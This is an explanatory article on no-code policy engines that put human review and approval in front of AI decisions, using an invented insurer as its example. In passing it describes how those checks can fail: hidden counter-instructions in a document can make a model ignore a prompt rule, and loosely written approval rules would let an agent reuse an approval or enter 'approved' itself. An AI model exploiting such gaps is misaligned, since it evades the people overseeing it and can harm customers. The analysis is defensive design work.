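# No-code policy engines for AI decisions: confidence thresholds, mandatory human approval and their limits

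## What a policy engine does with a model's decision

A policy engine is software that checks a proposed decision or action against stored rules and determines whether it goes ahead, waits for a person or is blocked. Companies have long used such engines to control which employees and devices can access which files and networks. They now also use them to check an AI model's output before it triggers an action, such as a payment or a letter to a customer. In a no-code engine, people set up the rules by filling in forms and tables, choosing from menus or typing plain sentences, so a compliance officer can create a rule like "no refusal without human approval" without writing a program.

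Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 guide from the US standards institute, describes a policy engine that makes and logs each decision to grant or deny access. A separate component, the enforcement point, carries out the decision; NIST's *Architecture and Builds* defines it as the location where enforcement happens. The 2020 guide compares this arrangement to an airport, where every passenger goes through a security checkpoint to reach the gates and is treated as trusted after that. The checkpoint can't control what happens further inside the terminal, so NIST advises putting the enforcement point as close as possible to what it protects.

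### One claim, from recommendation to outcome

An invented insurer will serve as the example throughout. Its model reads claims and recommends payment or refusal. With each recommendation comes a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should reflect how likely the recommendation is to be correct. The insurer has three rules:

- A recommendation with confidence below 0.90 goes to human review.
- Every refusal needs human approval.
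- Every payment above €5,000 needs human approval.

Suppose a customer claims €1,200 for a water-damaged floor, and the model recommends payment with a confidence of 0.96. The insurer's software turns the recommendation into a short record with named fields (claim number, recommendation, amount, confidence). The enforcement point, just ahead of the payment system, holds this record until the policy engine returns a result, so the recommendation alone does not trigger a payment.

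The engine then compares fields with rules. Fisher, Brickman and colleagues (2017), in *Attribute Based Access Control*, describe the general method: a rule tests the attributes of whoever makes a request, of the thing requested and of the circumstances. Here 0.96 is not below 0.90, "pay" is not "refuse", and €1,200 is not above €5,000. The engine returns "allow" and the payment goes out. At no point does the engine look at photographs of the floor or form a view on whether the model was right. It reads the record, and other claims produce other results:

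| Model's recommendation | Confidence | Rule that matches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €1,200 | 0.96 | none of the three | allow |
| Pay €1,200 | 0.81 | confidence below 0.90 | ask (review) |
| Pay €7,400 | 0.97 | payment above €5,000 | ask (approval) |
| Refuse | 0.99 | refusal | ask (approval) |
| Refuse | 0.72 | confidence below 0.90; refusal | ask (review and approval) |

For example, the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses the names allow, ask and deny for the three outcomes. An allow rule lets the action run without human confirmation, an ask rule requests confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the action.

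"Ask" suspends the case. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses work when a sensitive action comes up and resumes only after explicit approval. An administrator can also configure automatic approval, in which case no person at the insurer would review the request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents a research system whose users can answer "allow once" or "always allow this pattern". The "always" answer creates a permanent new allow rule, so a claims handler who clicked it to clear a queue would change the insurer's policy.

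None of the insurer's three rules blocks anything outright, but the insurer still has to decide when to deny, because an engine needs an answer for a record that matches no rule. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide engines, uses deny as that answer. The €1,200 payment for the floor would then fail, since none of the three rules mentions it. So the insurer also needs a rule that permits payment of any claim with a complete record, unless another rule catches it. A record without a confidence score does not qualify, and the engine blocks it. If the insurer instead allowed everything that no rule catches, the incomplete record could go straight to payment, because a test for "below 0.90" would have no number to compare. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's rules on individual parameters have the same gap, because they never match a request that leaves the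 parameter out.

Sometimes several rules match and their outcomes conflict. Claude Code checks deny rules before ask rules and ask rules before allow rules, and a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* uses the same order and reports that its engine returned the expected result in all nine test cases, though this confirms little beyond the engine's logic. With this order, the insurer's three rules always override the standing permission to pay. The research system with the "always allow" button instead acts on the first rule that matches, so a rule's place in the list can change the outcome.

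The engine logs every outcome. For the damaged floor, the entry would hold the claim number, the fields as they stood, the rules checked, the outcome and the time. If the case was held, it would also name the person who decided and record what they chose. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add the version of the rules in force. They also require rules to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output, so that an auditor can rerun an old case and reach the decision in the log. (Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops such an engine, and the paper is conceptual, without experiments.) A log alone cannot prevent a breach, so an engine that receives records only after the payments have gone out can only flag one.

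### Review for doubt, approval for stakes

The table shows two reasons for involving a person. In human review, a person decides a case the model was too unsure to settle. Human approval requires a person to authorise a decision, however confident the model is.

An insurer might want both a confidence threshold and mandatory human approval for large payments. Suppose each score is the true probability that the decision is correct, which is a large assumption, and that a wrong payment loses the whole sum. A €300 payment at 0.85 confidence then has an expected loss of €45 (15% of €300), while a €40,000 payment at 0.98 has an expected loss of €800 (2% of €40,000). With only the confidence threshold, the insurer would send the €300 claim to a person and pay the €40,000 claim automatically.

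Refusals raise a further problem because mistakes harm the customer. If the model issues 10,000 refusals at 0.99 confidence, about 100 of them are wrong even when the scores are accurate, and the confidence rule lets all 10,000 through. The approval rule requires a person to approve each refusal before it takes effect.

Approval rules also miss some cases. If the model cannot read a blurred invoice and recommends paying €900 with a confidence of 0.55, neither approval rule applies, because the sum is small and the outcome is not a refusal. Only the confidence rule brings in a person. One such payment hardly matters, but a few thousand a year would.

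A reviewer has to work out the answer to a case in which the model's confidence was low, while an approver gets a firm recommendation and has to look for a reason to reject it. The refusal at 0.72 matches both kinds of rule. The three rules don't specify whether a reviewer who decides to refuse the claim has also approved the refusal or whether a colleague has to sign, so the insurer must settle this.

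Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as a step that a governance system can call on. For them, the main task is designing the rule that determines when to call on it, what the approver sees and what approval permits afterwards. Without such a rule, they argue, a large set of AI systems will produce more requests than people can meaningfully check.

### An instruction in the prompt is not a rule

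If the insurer's model is a large language model, it works from a prompt, the text that the insurer's software supplies with each claim. The insurer could instead have tried the simpler step of adding a line to that prompt: "Never refuse a claim without a colleague's approval."

Kaptein and colleagues accept that such a line makes violations less likely, but they write that prompting "cannot *enforce* anything". The model may overlook or misread the line, or someone may get the model to ignore it, for example by hiding counter-instructions in a document that the model has to read. When that happens, nothing checks the model's output before it reaches the customer.

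An enforced rule holds whatever the model outputs. The system that sends the insurer's letters accepts a refusal only through the enforcement point, which releases it only when there is an approval in the log, so the model's recommendation alone cannot send a refusal letter. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do, but the surrounding program determines what it can do. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advertises its engine as "a single checkpoint the LLM can’t circumvent", but limits that claim to traffic that customers route through the checkpoint. The insurer's rule would likewise fail if refusals could reach the letter system without passing through the enforcement point.

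Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary when an AI system chooses whether to consult the engine, and enforced when every action must pass through the engine before it runs. In their view, only enforced compliance supports a verifiable guarantee. They would still keep the prompt instruction, because a model that usually follows it will propose fewer actions that the engine has to block.

### Predictions and tool calls

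So far the insurer's model has produced one recommendation per claim, and other software has done the rest. Many companies now use agents, AI systems that carry out a task by taking actions through other software. An agent at the insurer might open the claim, look up the customer's contract, ask a repair firm for a quote and request a payment. Each request to another program is a tool call.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. With the original model, the prediction that a claim was valid led to a recommendation to pay, then to a decision by the engine or a person, and finally to a bank transfer by another system. An agent with access to the payment tool can carry out all four steps without stopping. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore move the enforcement point to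 the tool call, the last point before the transfer.

The engine now reads the fields of a payment request, which include the name of the tool and inputs such as the payee and the amount. The request may not contain a confidence score, in which case the insurer's 0.90 rule can't be applied unless someone adds one. The €5,000 rule is still easy to apply, but it can miss payments that exceed the limit only when added together. If an agent pays €3,000 twice on the same claim, each call is below the limit even though the total is €6,000.

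To catch this, the engine has to keep track of earlier steps. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that do this. One can require an approval before a transfer, and another can keep a running total under a budget. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy more generally as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ) that returns the probability that a proposed action would break the policy. A is the agent's identity, P the path of steps it has taken, s\* the proposed action, and Σ a record that the engine keeps across all the organisation's agents. The plain €5,000 limit needs only s\*. A running total for one agent also needs P, and if two agents can each pay €3,000 on the same claim, the engine needs Σ as well.

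*Towards Selection as Power* (2026) points out that rule engines usually sit at the end of the decision process. They check the option they are given, so even an engine with memory cannot detect that an agent has already discarded a better option or put together a set of options that all trivially satisfy the rules.

### Who answers for the rules

Compliance staff work out what laws and regulators require of a company and whether it meets those requirements. Article 46 of Solvency II, the EU's main law on insurers, requires insurers to have a compliance function that advises the board on the law and assesses how legal changes may affect the business. The article appears in *Internal control*, published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor.

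The board keeps ultimate responsibility under Article 40 of the same law, set out in EIOPA's *Responsibility of the administrative, management or supervisory body*. Compliance staff who answer for the rules therefore answer to the board for what the rules contain. In August 2025, EIOPA (2025) published an opinion on insurers' use of AI that covers topics including record-keeping and human oversight. A note on that opinion by the Actuarial Association of Europe, AAE (2025), lists compliance, audit, the data protection officer and the actuaries as participants, with the board accountable. Insurers also remain responsible for AI systems they buy from others.

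Programmers have no comparable mandate. They can confirm that the engine correctly compares an amount with €5,000, but whether that is the right limit, or whether a partial payment counts as a refusal, depends on the law and on how much risk the company will accept. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* lists legal interpretation and risk tolerance among the decisions that stay with the organisation, whatever its engine can automate.

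In many companies, a compliance officer who wants a different limit has to describe it to a developer and wait. Makers of no-code engines promise to remove that step. AWS says in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) that compliance teams can define rules without touching the agent's code. Kaptein and colleagues propose a library of templates in which an officer picks a pattern, such as approval before a certain kind of action, and fills in the values, which they say takes "governance judgment but not programming". Developers would still connect the engine to the payment system and keep it running, but the officer could lower a limit from €5,000 to €3,000 without their help.

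## How a rule is entered in a form and carried out

How much a compliance officer can do without a developer depends on whether the product accepts rules through a form, a table or a text box for plain sentences. In each case, the software stores the entry as structured text, and the engine runs that text even if it differs from what the officer meant.

### Condition forms

Amazon Augmented AI (A2I) is an AWS service that passes uncertain model results to human reviewers. Its most detailed form is for Amazon Textract, which reads scanned documents. Textract might read a claim form and return the field "Claim amount" with the value "€1,200" and confidence scores on a scale up to 100.

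According to AWS's *Create a Human Review Workflow*, the officer names the workflow, chooses Textract as the task type and sets the conditions for a review, which can be low confidence in a field, a missing field or selection in a random sample of a set percentage of all documents. The officer then writes instructions for the reviewers and picks the team to receive the cases.

A2I stores these conditions as JSON, a text format made up of named fields and values, which AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract* sets out. If the insurer wanted to check the claim amount, catch forms without a contract number and sample 5% of everything, the stored text would look like this:

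```json
{ "Conditions": [
  { "ConditionType": "ImportantFormKeyConfidenceCheck",
    "ConditionParameters": {
      "ImportantFormKey": "Claim amount",
      "KeyValueBlockConfidenceLessThan": 90,
      "WordBlockConfidenceLessThan": 90 } },
  { "ConditionType": "MissingImportantFormKey",
    "ConditionParameters": { "ImportantFormKey": "Contract number" } },
  { "ConditionType": "Sampling",
    "ConditionParameters": { "RandomSamplingPercentage": 5 } }
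] }
```

A review starts if any one condition is met. The condition for the claim amount has two thresholds, one for the pairing of field and value and one for the words that Textract read. In AWS's examples, such a condition is met only when both scores are below their thresholds. Suppose Textract is 97% confident that it has found the claim amount, but misreads a smudged €1,200 as €7,200 with a word confidence of 55%. Because 97% is above the 90% threshold, this condition doesn't send the amount to a reviewer. To catch the misreading, the insurer needs a separate condition for each score. AWS's examples differ on whether every word in the field has to fall below the threshold or just one, so the insurer would have to test this on real documents.

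Even AWS's documentation contains a rule that doesn't match its description. According to the description, the rule sends reviewers 5% of the pay dates that Textract read with high confidence, meaning that the word score and the pair score are both above 90. The JSON instead selects dates with a word score above 90 and a pair score below 90, so a customer who copied it would sample the wrong group.

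Of the three conditions, only random sampling can select a document for human review when Textract found every field but gave high confidence scores to wrong values. According to AWS, resubmitting the same document doesn't produce a new draw, so staff can't use resubmission to change whether it is selected.

However, the insurer uses its own claims model, which A2I treats as a custom task, and custom tasks have no condition form. According to AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI FAQs*, the customer writes the conditions in code, and AWS adds that every call from that code results in a review. The insurer's 0.90 threshold would therefore be in code, and the compliance officer would need a developer to change it. AWS closed A2I to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features.

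A more recent form comes from Ascend, a small vendor of software for controlling agents. Ascend's *Visual Policy Builder* divides a rule into three blocks. Under "when", the officer selects the kind of action, such as a write to a production database. Under "and", the officer adds conditions, such as a risk score of 40 or more. The "then" block contains the outcomes: allow, deny, require approval or escalate to a senior approver. For an approval, the officer also sets the approver's rank and a time limit.

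Unlike a high confidence score, a high risk score in Ascend calls for more caution. The two scores also measure different things, so a model can be quite sure about a dangerous action. The conditions listed in the form include the time of day, the user's role and the sensitivity of the data, but not an amount of money. Someone would have to build the insurer's €5,000 limit into the risk score outside the form.

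Products also differ in what they do when the officer leaves a form blank. If a customer sets up A2I for Textract through code and gives no conditions, AWS sends every document to a person. In Gumloop, whose customers build agents that work with other apps, the approval menu for each connected app is initially set to "Always allow", so an agent can read, write and delete until someone changes the setting.

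### Decision tables

A form usually shows one rule at a time, which makes it hard to see how several rules interact. A decision table shows them together. The best-known format is Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. DMN specifies how people draw a table and how software evaluates it. Each row is a rule, with conditions on the left and the result on the right. A dash in a condition means any value matches.

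The insurer's three rules take up three rows. A fourth row holds the standing permission to pay:

| Row | Recommendation | Confidence | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | below 0.90 | – | ask (review) |
| 2 | refuse | – | – | ask (approval) |
| 3 | pay | – | above €5,000 | ask (approval) |
| 4 | pay | 0.90 or more | up to €5,000 | allow |

The refusal with a confidence of 0.72 matches rows 1 and 2, which have different outcomes. DMN settles such cases with a hit policy, a setting that the author chooses for the whole table and marks with a letter:

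| Hit policy | What it does | Result for the refusal at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Unique (U) | permits only one matching row | error |
| Any (A) | permits several, if their outcomes are the same | error |
| First (F) | takes the highest matching row in the table | review |
| Priority (P) | takes the outcome that the author ranked highest | approval, if the author ranked it above review |
| Collect (C) | returns every matching outcome | review and approval |

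Two further policies, rule order and output order, also return every match but sort the results. The insurer wants both review and approval, so it needs one of the policies that return every match. Under "first", the case would go to a reviewer but wouldn't require approval. If rows 1 and 2 were swapped, it would require approval but skip the review. The DMN standard advises against "first" because a reader can't understand a row without checking all the rows above it.

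"Unique" is the default, and it requires the author to settle every overlap in advance. The insurer would need six rows, two for refusals (above and below 0.90) and four for payments (above and below 0.90, each with a small and a large amount). The row for refusals below 0.90 would list both review and approval as requirements. Software can check such a table for gaps and overlaps before anyone uses it. However, one more yes-or-no condition could double the table to twelve rows.

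A €1,200 payment without a confidence score matches neither row 1 nor row 4, because in DMN a comparison with a missing number is not true. The table then returns nothing, so the insurer should set the table's default outcome to "deny".

### From a sentence to a Cedar rule

With Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which AWS released for general use in March 2026, the officer can type the rule as a sentence. The product checks agents' tool calls as they pass through an AgentCore gateway. Developers have to set up the gateway and the policy engine first, because the authoring service needs the list of tools and their inputs.

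AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* uses a refund limit as its example. The officer types "Allow refund-agent to process refunds under $500", and the service drafts a rule in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules. Slightly shortened, the result looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal is OAuthUser,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
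)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The first part specifies who may do what and through which gateway, and the "when" part adds the conditions. The service checks the draft against the tools' inputs. It also runs what AWS calls automated reasoning, a logical analysis that can find rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Neither check can confirm that the officer meant $500.

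In an example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, an agent calls the refund tool for order 12345 with an amount of $450. The gateway takes the user's identity from a login token and the amount from the tool call, and sends both to the engine in one request. The engine finds that the user, the tool and the gateway match the rule and that the amount is below the rule's $500 limit, so it returns "allow" and the gateway forwards the call.

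Cedar denies a $700 refund even though no rule prohibits it, because it denies any request that no rule permits. AWS calls this default deny. Cedar also denies a refund of exactly $500, because the stored rule requires an amount less than 500. An officer who wants to allow refunds "up to $500", rather than "under $500", needs a different rule.

One matching permit is enough to allow a refund, so this rule doesn't cap refunds at $500. If a colleague later adds a rule that permits all users to process refunds, the $700 refund goes through. To set a cap, the officer has to write a forbid rule for refunds of $500 or more. In Cedar, as in Claude Code, a forbid rule overrides every permit, including any added later, which is why AWS recommends forbid rules for compliance requirements.

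The order of the rules makes no difference in Cedar, unlike in a DMN table set to "first". AWS says it has proved this with automated reasoning, and has also proved that Cedar denies requests by default and that forbid rules override permit rules. Ascend gives each rule a priority number, with low numbers for critical security rules, and warns that a critical rule with the wrong priority may be overridden by another rule. An officer who adds a rule to Ascend's system therefore has to know the priority numbers of the existing rules, while in Cedar the officer only has to know whether a forbid rule applies.

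Missing values can still prevent a forbid rule from working. If a rule tests a field that the request doesn't contain, the evaluation produces an error and the engine ignores the rule, according to Cedar's security guide. Ignoring a permit rule is harmless because it only removes a permission. But suppose the insurer permits all payments and forbids those with a confidence below 0.90. A payment without a score would cause an error in the forbid rule, so the engine would skip that rule and allow the payment. The insurer can prevent this by forbidding every payment *unless* a score exists and is at least 0.90. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the guide to a toolkit that runs Cedar inside an agent program, describes stricter handling, in which any evaluation error blocks the tool call.

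### Testing a rule before it blocks anything

An officer who has just written a rule can't easily predict how many cases it will catch. AgentCore therefore has a log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates a rule on live requests and records the result but doesn't act on it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends starting a rule in this mode and switching it to active once the results look right.

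The most useful figure is the number of "decision flips", requests where the outcome would have changed if the rule had been active. For a new refund limit, a flip is a refund that went through but would have been blocked by the limit. If the count stays at zero, AWS concludes that activating the rule won't block current traffic. Zero flips can also mean that a mistake in the rule keeps it from matching any requests, so the officer should check the number of matches too.

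The engine tests each log-only rule against the active rules but not against other log-only rules. Suppose the insurer wants to raise its refund limit from $500 to $1,000 and also forbid refunds to newly opened accounts. During the test, the engine already denies every refund of $500 or more, so the new-account rule changes none of those decisions. The insurer would learn how often the rule blocks refunds under $500, but not how often it will block refunds between $500 and $1,000 once both changes are live.

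Log-only mode can be set for a single rule or for the whole engine, and the engine's setting takes precedence. A rule marked "active" blocks nothing if the gateway runs its engine in log-only mode. The officer might see "active" next to the refund limit while refunds of any size go through.

AWS also recommends log-only mode for choosing thresholds. Since June 2026, rules can use the results of Guardrails, AWS's filters for harmful content and similar problems, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A rule might forbid a request when a filter's confidence that a message contains violence is above 0.7. AWS advises customers to collect scores for days or weeks, have people classify a sample from the high, middle and low ranges, and set the threshold from the results. The insurer can use the same method, although its confidence score measures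 something different from a filter's score. It can count from the log how many cases a threshold of 0.90 would send to reviewers, but it needs people to check a sample to find out whether those are the cases the model got wrong.

### How permit and deny become "ask"

Cedar returns only permit or deny, so it can't hold a case for human review. It also evaluates each request separately. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, a language AWS released to get around this second limit. Customers use it to write rules that depend on an agent's earlier steps in the same session, such as requiring an approval before a payment.

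Suppose the insurer's agent wants to pay a claim of €7,400:

1. The agent calls the payment tool. The session contains no approval, so the engine denies the call.
2. The agent calls an approval tool with the claim number and the amount, and the tool shows the case to a claims manager.
3. The manager approves. The tool returns this answer, and the gateway records it.
4. The agent calls the payment tool again. The engine finds the approval and permits the payment.

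In simplified form, the rule behind these steps is:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_claim", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 5000 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"approve_payment"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.claim: context.input.claim,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    output.approved: true }
};
```

The rule blocks payments above €5,000 unless the approval tool has returned a yes for the same claim and amount within the last hour. The insurer also needs ordinary permits for both tools. Developers have to build the approval tool, and the agent has to retry the payment, because the policy engine doesn't contact the manager or keep the payment pending.

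Other products have a built-in setting for human approval. In AIP, a policy format for agents' tool calls, an administrator can set a tool's action to "ask". The software then intercepts each call to that tool, opens a dialog box on the user's computer and forwards the call only if the user agrees. This takes one line to configure, but the approver is whoever is using the agent, which would not satisfy an insurer that wants a manager's signature.

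Small details in a Dogwood rule determine how much an approval covers. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, the approval for a share sale must match the stock and the number of shares. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a blog post about a private bank, has a looser rule. It requires an approval for trades of $25,000 or more but doesn't check that the approval matches the trade. The agent could therefore use an adviser's approval of a $30,000 purchase of one stock to buy $300,000 of another.

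The bank's rule also checks for the word "approved" in the approval tool's input, which the caller fills in. If the agent can call this tool, it could enter "approved" itself, and only a check inside the tool would stop it. The share-sale rule avoids this by testing the tool's output.

A third weakness comes from how Cedar and Dogwood combine rules. The blog post presents the bank's controls as separate permits, one of which allows any trade if the agent looked up a market price in the previous 30 seconds. If the bank loaded these rules together as printed, a $30,000 trade with a fresh price would go through without approval, because a single matching permit is enough. The insurer's rule above doesn't have this problem because it is a forbid rule with an exception.

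Under the insurer's rule, the agent could still use one approval to pay the same €7,400 twice within the hour. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to limit an approval to a single use by requiring that no payment has gone through since the approval. According to the guide, the engine takes a moment to record a completed call, so the agent should wait for the approval to appear in the history before it tries to pay.

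According to InfoQ, Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on conditions about earlier events, so AWS built Dogwood as a separate language. Rules about human approval therefore don't get the full logical check that a simple refund limit does, even though they are much easier to get wrong.

### Who gets the case, and what happens if nobody answers

A rule that ends in "ask" needs a person to answer. According to AWS, A2I customers can choose their own employees, outside companies or Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They can also set how many people receive each case. An insurer would be unlikely to send medical invoices to an online marketplace, so it would set up a team of its own staff. Ascend assigns approvals by rank instead, with level 3 for a manager and level 4 for a senior manager.

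Entering an approver's name in a form doesn't always mean that the software will notify them. Waxell's *Approval Policy*, the documentation of another agent-control product, describes a form where the officer can list approvers by email address or group. The software attaches this list to the record of the blocked action, and the customer's own approval system has to contact the approvers and handle the approval. The list is empty by default. The form also has a cost threshold of 100, which applies to the cost the agent has run up so far. An officer who mistook this for a payment limit and entered 5,000 would not limit payments at all.

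Approvers also go on holiday or have too many cases, so the rule needs a time limit. A2I has two, one for how long a case stays available to reviewers and one for how long a reviewer may work on it. When the time runs out, the software can do one of four things:

- **Keep the case open.** This is the default in the workflow software of Orkes when the time for assigned staff runs out, after which anyone can pick up the task.
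- **Pass it on.** Ascend has a box to tick for escalation when nobody responds.
- **Stop.** Orkes customers can choose to end the whole process with an error. AgentCore has the same effect without any setting, because a payment without a recorded approval stays blocked.
- **Go ahead.** The software treats silence as consent.

The best choice depends on whom it harms. If the insurer treats an unanswered approval request as approved, customers will receive refusals that nobody has read. If it stops the case, a customer with a flooded kitchen may wait for a payment that nobody has rejected. Passing the case to a senior manager avoids both problems as long as there are few such cases.

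Suppose the insurer's rules produce 400 requests for approval a day, and ten approvers can each handle 30. That leaves 100 requests unanswered every day. If they stay open, the backlog reaches 2,000 cases after 20 working days. Passing them on sends them to a few senior managers, who have even less time. The time-out setting therefore determines the outcome of a quarter of the requests, although the officer may have filled it in last and without much thought. Log-only mode helps because the insurer can count how many cases a rule would hold before deciding how many approvers it needs.

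Approvals also have time limits. According to AWS, a Dogwood rule can look back 24 hours at most, so an agent can't use an approval from Friday to make a payment on Monday. The manager would have to approve the payment again.

### Separate roles for authors and approvers

Companies usually have different people make rules and approve cases under them. A claims manager with both powers could raise the €5,000 limit to €50,000, make a payment without approval and lower the limit again. At the insurer, compliance staff should therefore be able to edit rules but not approve payments, and claims managers should be able to approve payments but not edit rules. A second person should also have to agree to any rule change, because lowering a threshold can affect thousands of cases, while approving a payment affects one.

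If the insurer requires two approvals for very large claims, it will want them from two people, but the software may not enforce this by itself. Ascend has a checkbox for dual approval. In AgentCore, a rule can require two approvals, but AWS notes that the engine counts events, not people, so one manager could satisfy the rule by clicking twice. The approval tool has to check that the approvals come from different people.

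### Versions and the audit log

When the officer changes a rule, the old version must remain available, since complaints and audits often concern decisions made months earlier. Ascend keeps a history of all changes and can restore an earlier version. Software should also reject an invalid update. The Strands Agents toolkit checks new rules before loading them and keeps using the old ones if the new ones are invalid.

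Kaptein and colleagues advise logging the version of the rules, which matters in AgentCore because a rule keeps its identifier when someone edits it. If a log entry contains only the identifier, an auditor can't tell whether the threshold was 0.70 or 0.65 at the time. The date and time don't always settle the question, because AWS says that changes take a few seconds to reach the engine, and requests in those seconds may still have been checked against the old rule.

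Changes can also affect cases already waiting. If an officer adds or edits a Dogwood rule, AWS ends all open sessions that depend on such rules, and new sessions start with an empty history. A manager's approval from 11:55 is lost if the officer changes the limit at noon, before the payment has gone out. The insurer could make such changes in the evening, when few approvals are outstanding. With other products, the insurer may have to decide for itself whether a claim held under the old limit of €5,000 falls under a new limit of €3,000.

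The event history that a Dogwood rule uses can't also serve as an audit log, because AgentCore deletes the events after 24 hours, according to AWS. The insurer has to store its records elsewhere for as long as the law requires. It also has to enable tracing to get the detailed trace of each request from AWS.

The log is least informative about cases that no rule covered. Cedar returns each decision with a list of the rules that determined it. The list includes the identifier of any forbid rule that blocked a payment, but according to Cedar's documentation, it is empty when the engine blocks a payment because no permit matched. An auditor who finds an entry with an empty list knows that the payment was not permitted but not which condition it failed, and has to compare the stored request with every permit in force that day.

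## Four views on who should decide when a person steps in

With these tools, the insurer's compliance officer can set a threshold, test it and trace its effects in the log. People who sell, build and study such systems disagree about whether the officer should have this job. Vendors of no-code products say the officer should. Many engineers would rather write the rules themselves, some AI researchers would let a model learn when to refer a decision to a person, and critics of human oversight doubt that human approval protects the customer at all.

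### Compliance staff should write the rules

The case for leaving rules to the people who know the business is older than AI agents. In its *Business Rules Manifesto* (2003), the Business Rules Group asks for rules to come from "knowledgeable business people" and for tools that help them write, check and manage those rules. These requests appear in Article 9, titled "Of, By and For Business People, Not IT People".

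The group objected to keeping a rule such as "no refusal without approval" only in the claims program's code, where nobody but a programmer can find it. It wanted companies to keep rules separate from the programs that use them, write them as ordinary sentences and run them directly in a rules engine, so that no programmer has to translate them. It also wanted few rules, because every rule costs the business something.

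A commentary at BRCommunity, a website for people who work with business rules, is blunter: "IT professionals simply shouldn't be the ones to determine whether business logic 'works'." The commentator reasons that a program can run perfectly and still produce the wrong result. If a developer misunderstands the insurer's policy and blocks every payment above €5,000, no error message will appear.

BRCommunity's *Self-service Rule Maintenance for the Real World* gives three practical reasons for letting business staff change rules themselves. They know why a rule should change, they are the first to notice when a rule does harm, and they are more likely to get the change right the first time. Programmers would need an explanation and are probably "too busy to do anything about it until next quarter". That wait can be a legal problem for a compliance officer. If a court rules that a partial payment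 counts as a refusal, every partial payment made before someone updates the rule may break the insurer's own approval policy, and perhaps the law. The officer could update the rule the same day. The officer's department, unlike the developers, also answers to the board for the rules.

The same ambition shaped the decision tables of DMN. The Object Management Group's *Decision Model and Notation* (2015) gives its main goal as a notation "readily understandable by all business users". This aim is more modest than the Business Rules Group's, since the standard still leaves it to developers to automate the decisions that analysts have drawn up.

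Makers of agent platforms have returned to the larger promise. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) offered compliance teams a way to "set up, understand, and audit rules without writing custom code". AWS made much the same promise at the general release in March 2026. Unlike in 2003, a language model now drafts the formal rule, so the compliance officer doesn't have to learn a notation.

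FICO, which sells rules engines, admits in *The secret of business user rule maintenance* that business users don't want to "maintain rules" any more than they want to write code. They want to catch a new kind of fraud or carry out a new regulation. FICO's answer is to make changing a rule look like ordinary business work, with nothing on the screen that resembles programming. But whoever designs that screen decides which rules business users can express.

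### Engineers should write the rules as code

Advocates of policy as code want rules to go through the same checks as any other software. TechTarget traces the idea to infrastructure as code, a practice that spread about a decade ago. Engineers stopped configuring servers by hand, described the setup they wanted in files, stored the files under version control and let software apply them. Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, does something similar for rules, which engineers write in a language called Rego. The insurer's two approval rules might look like this, with a test at the end:

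```
package claims

needs_approval if input.recommendation == "refuse"

needs_approval if {
  input.recommendation == "pay"
  input.amount > 5000
}

test_payment_without_amount if {
  needs_approval with input as {"recommendation": "pay"}
}
```

The test gives the rules a payment with no amount and checks that they require approval. It fails because a missing amount can't be greater than 5,000 and the payment is not a refusal. The engineer sees the failure before the rule goes live and adds a line for missing amounts. A colleague reads the change and approves it. The test stays in the file and runs on every later edit, so anyone who reopens the gap will notice.

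CNCF, the foundation that hosts OPA, argues that written policies quickly go out of date, while teams can version, test and keep improving policies in code. It adds that the engine collects audit evidence as "a byproduct of standard operations". But CNCF recommends engines like OPA for clear yes-or-no rules, such as a ban on publicly accessible storage. For the grey areas that AI-written code creates, it suggests adding reviews by language models and by people.

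The best-known objection to business-written rules comes from Martin Fowler, a programmer and software design writer. Fowler (2008), in *Business Readable DSL*, starts with COBOL, a programming language that was supposed to let people write software without programmers. It didn't, so he asks what makes each later scheme different. In his view, programming takes a talent for giving a machine precise instructions and organising large numbers of them so that people can follow them. Using a form or a menu doesn't give someone that talent. Companies that buy tools for non-programmers therefore tend to end up with "programmers-in-fact", such as a compliance officer who spends the week maintaining a decision table that no colleague understands.

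Fowler (2009) writes in *Rules Engine* that the promise of letting business people specify the rules themselves "rarely works out in practice", because rules that look sensible individually can behave in unexpected ways together. The danger is greatest with chaining, where one rule changes a fact that another rule tests. For example, an insurer might have one rule that marks customers as high-risk after three claims in a year, and another that requires approval for all high-risk customers. If the fraud team lowers the threshold to two claims, the approval queue may double even though nobody has changed an approval rule.

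Cedar avoids this problem because its rules only permit or forbid a request and don't alter the facts. One rule can still undermine another, as with the broad permit that made the $500 refund limit ineffective.

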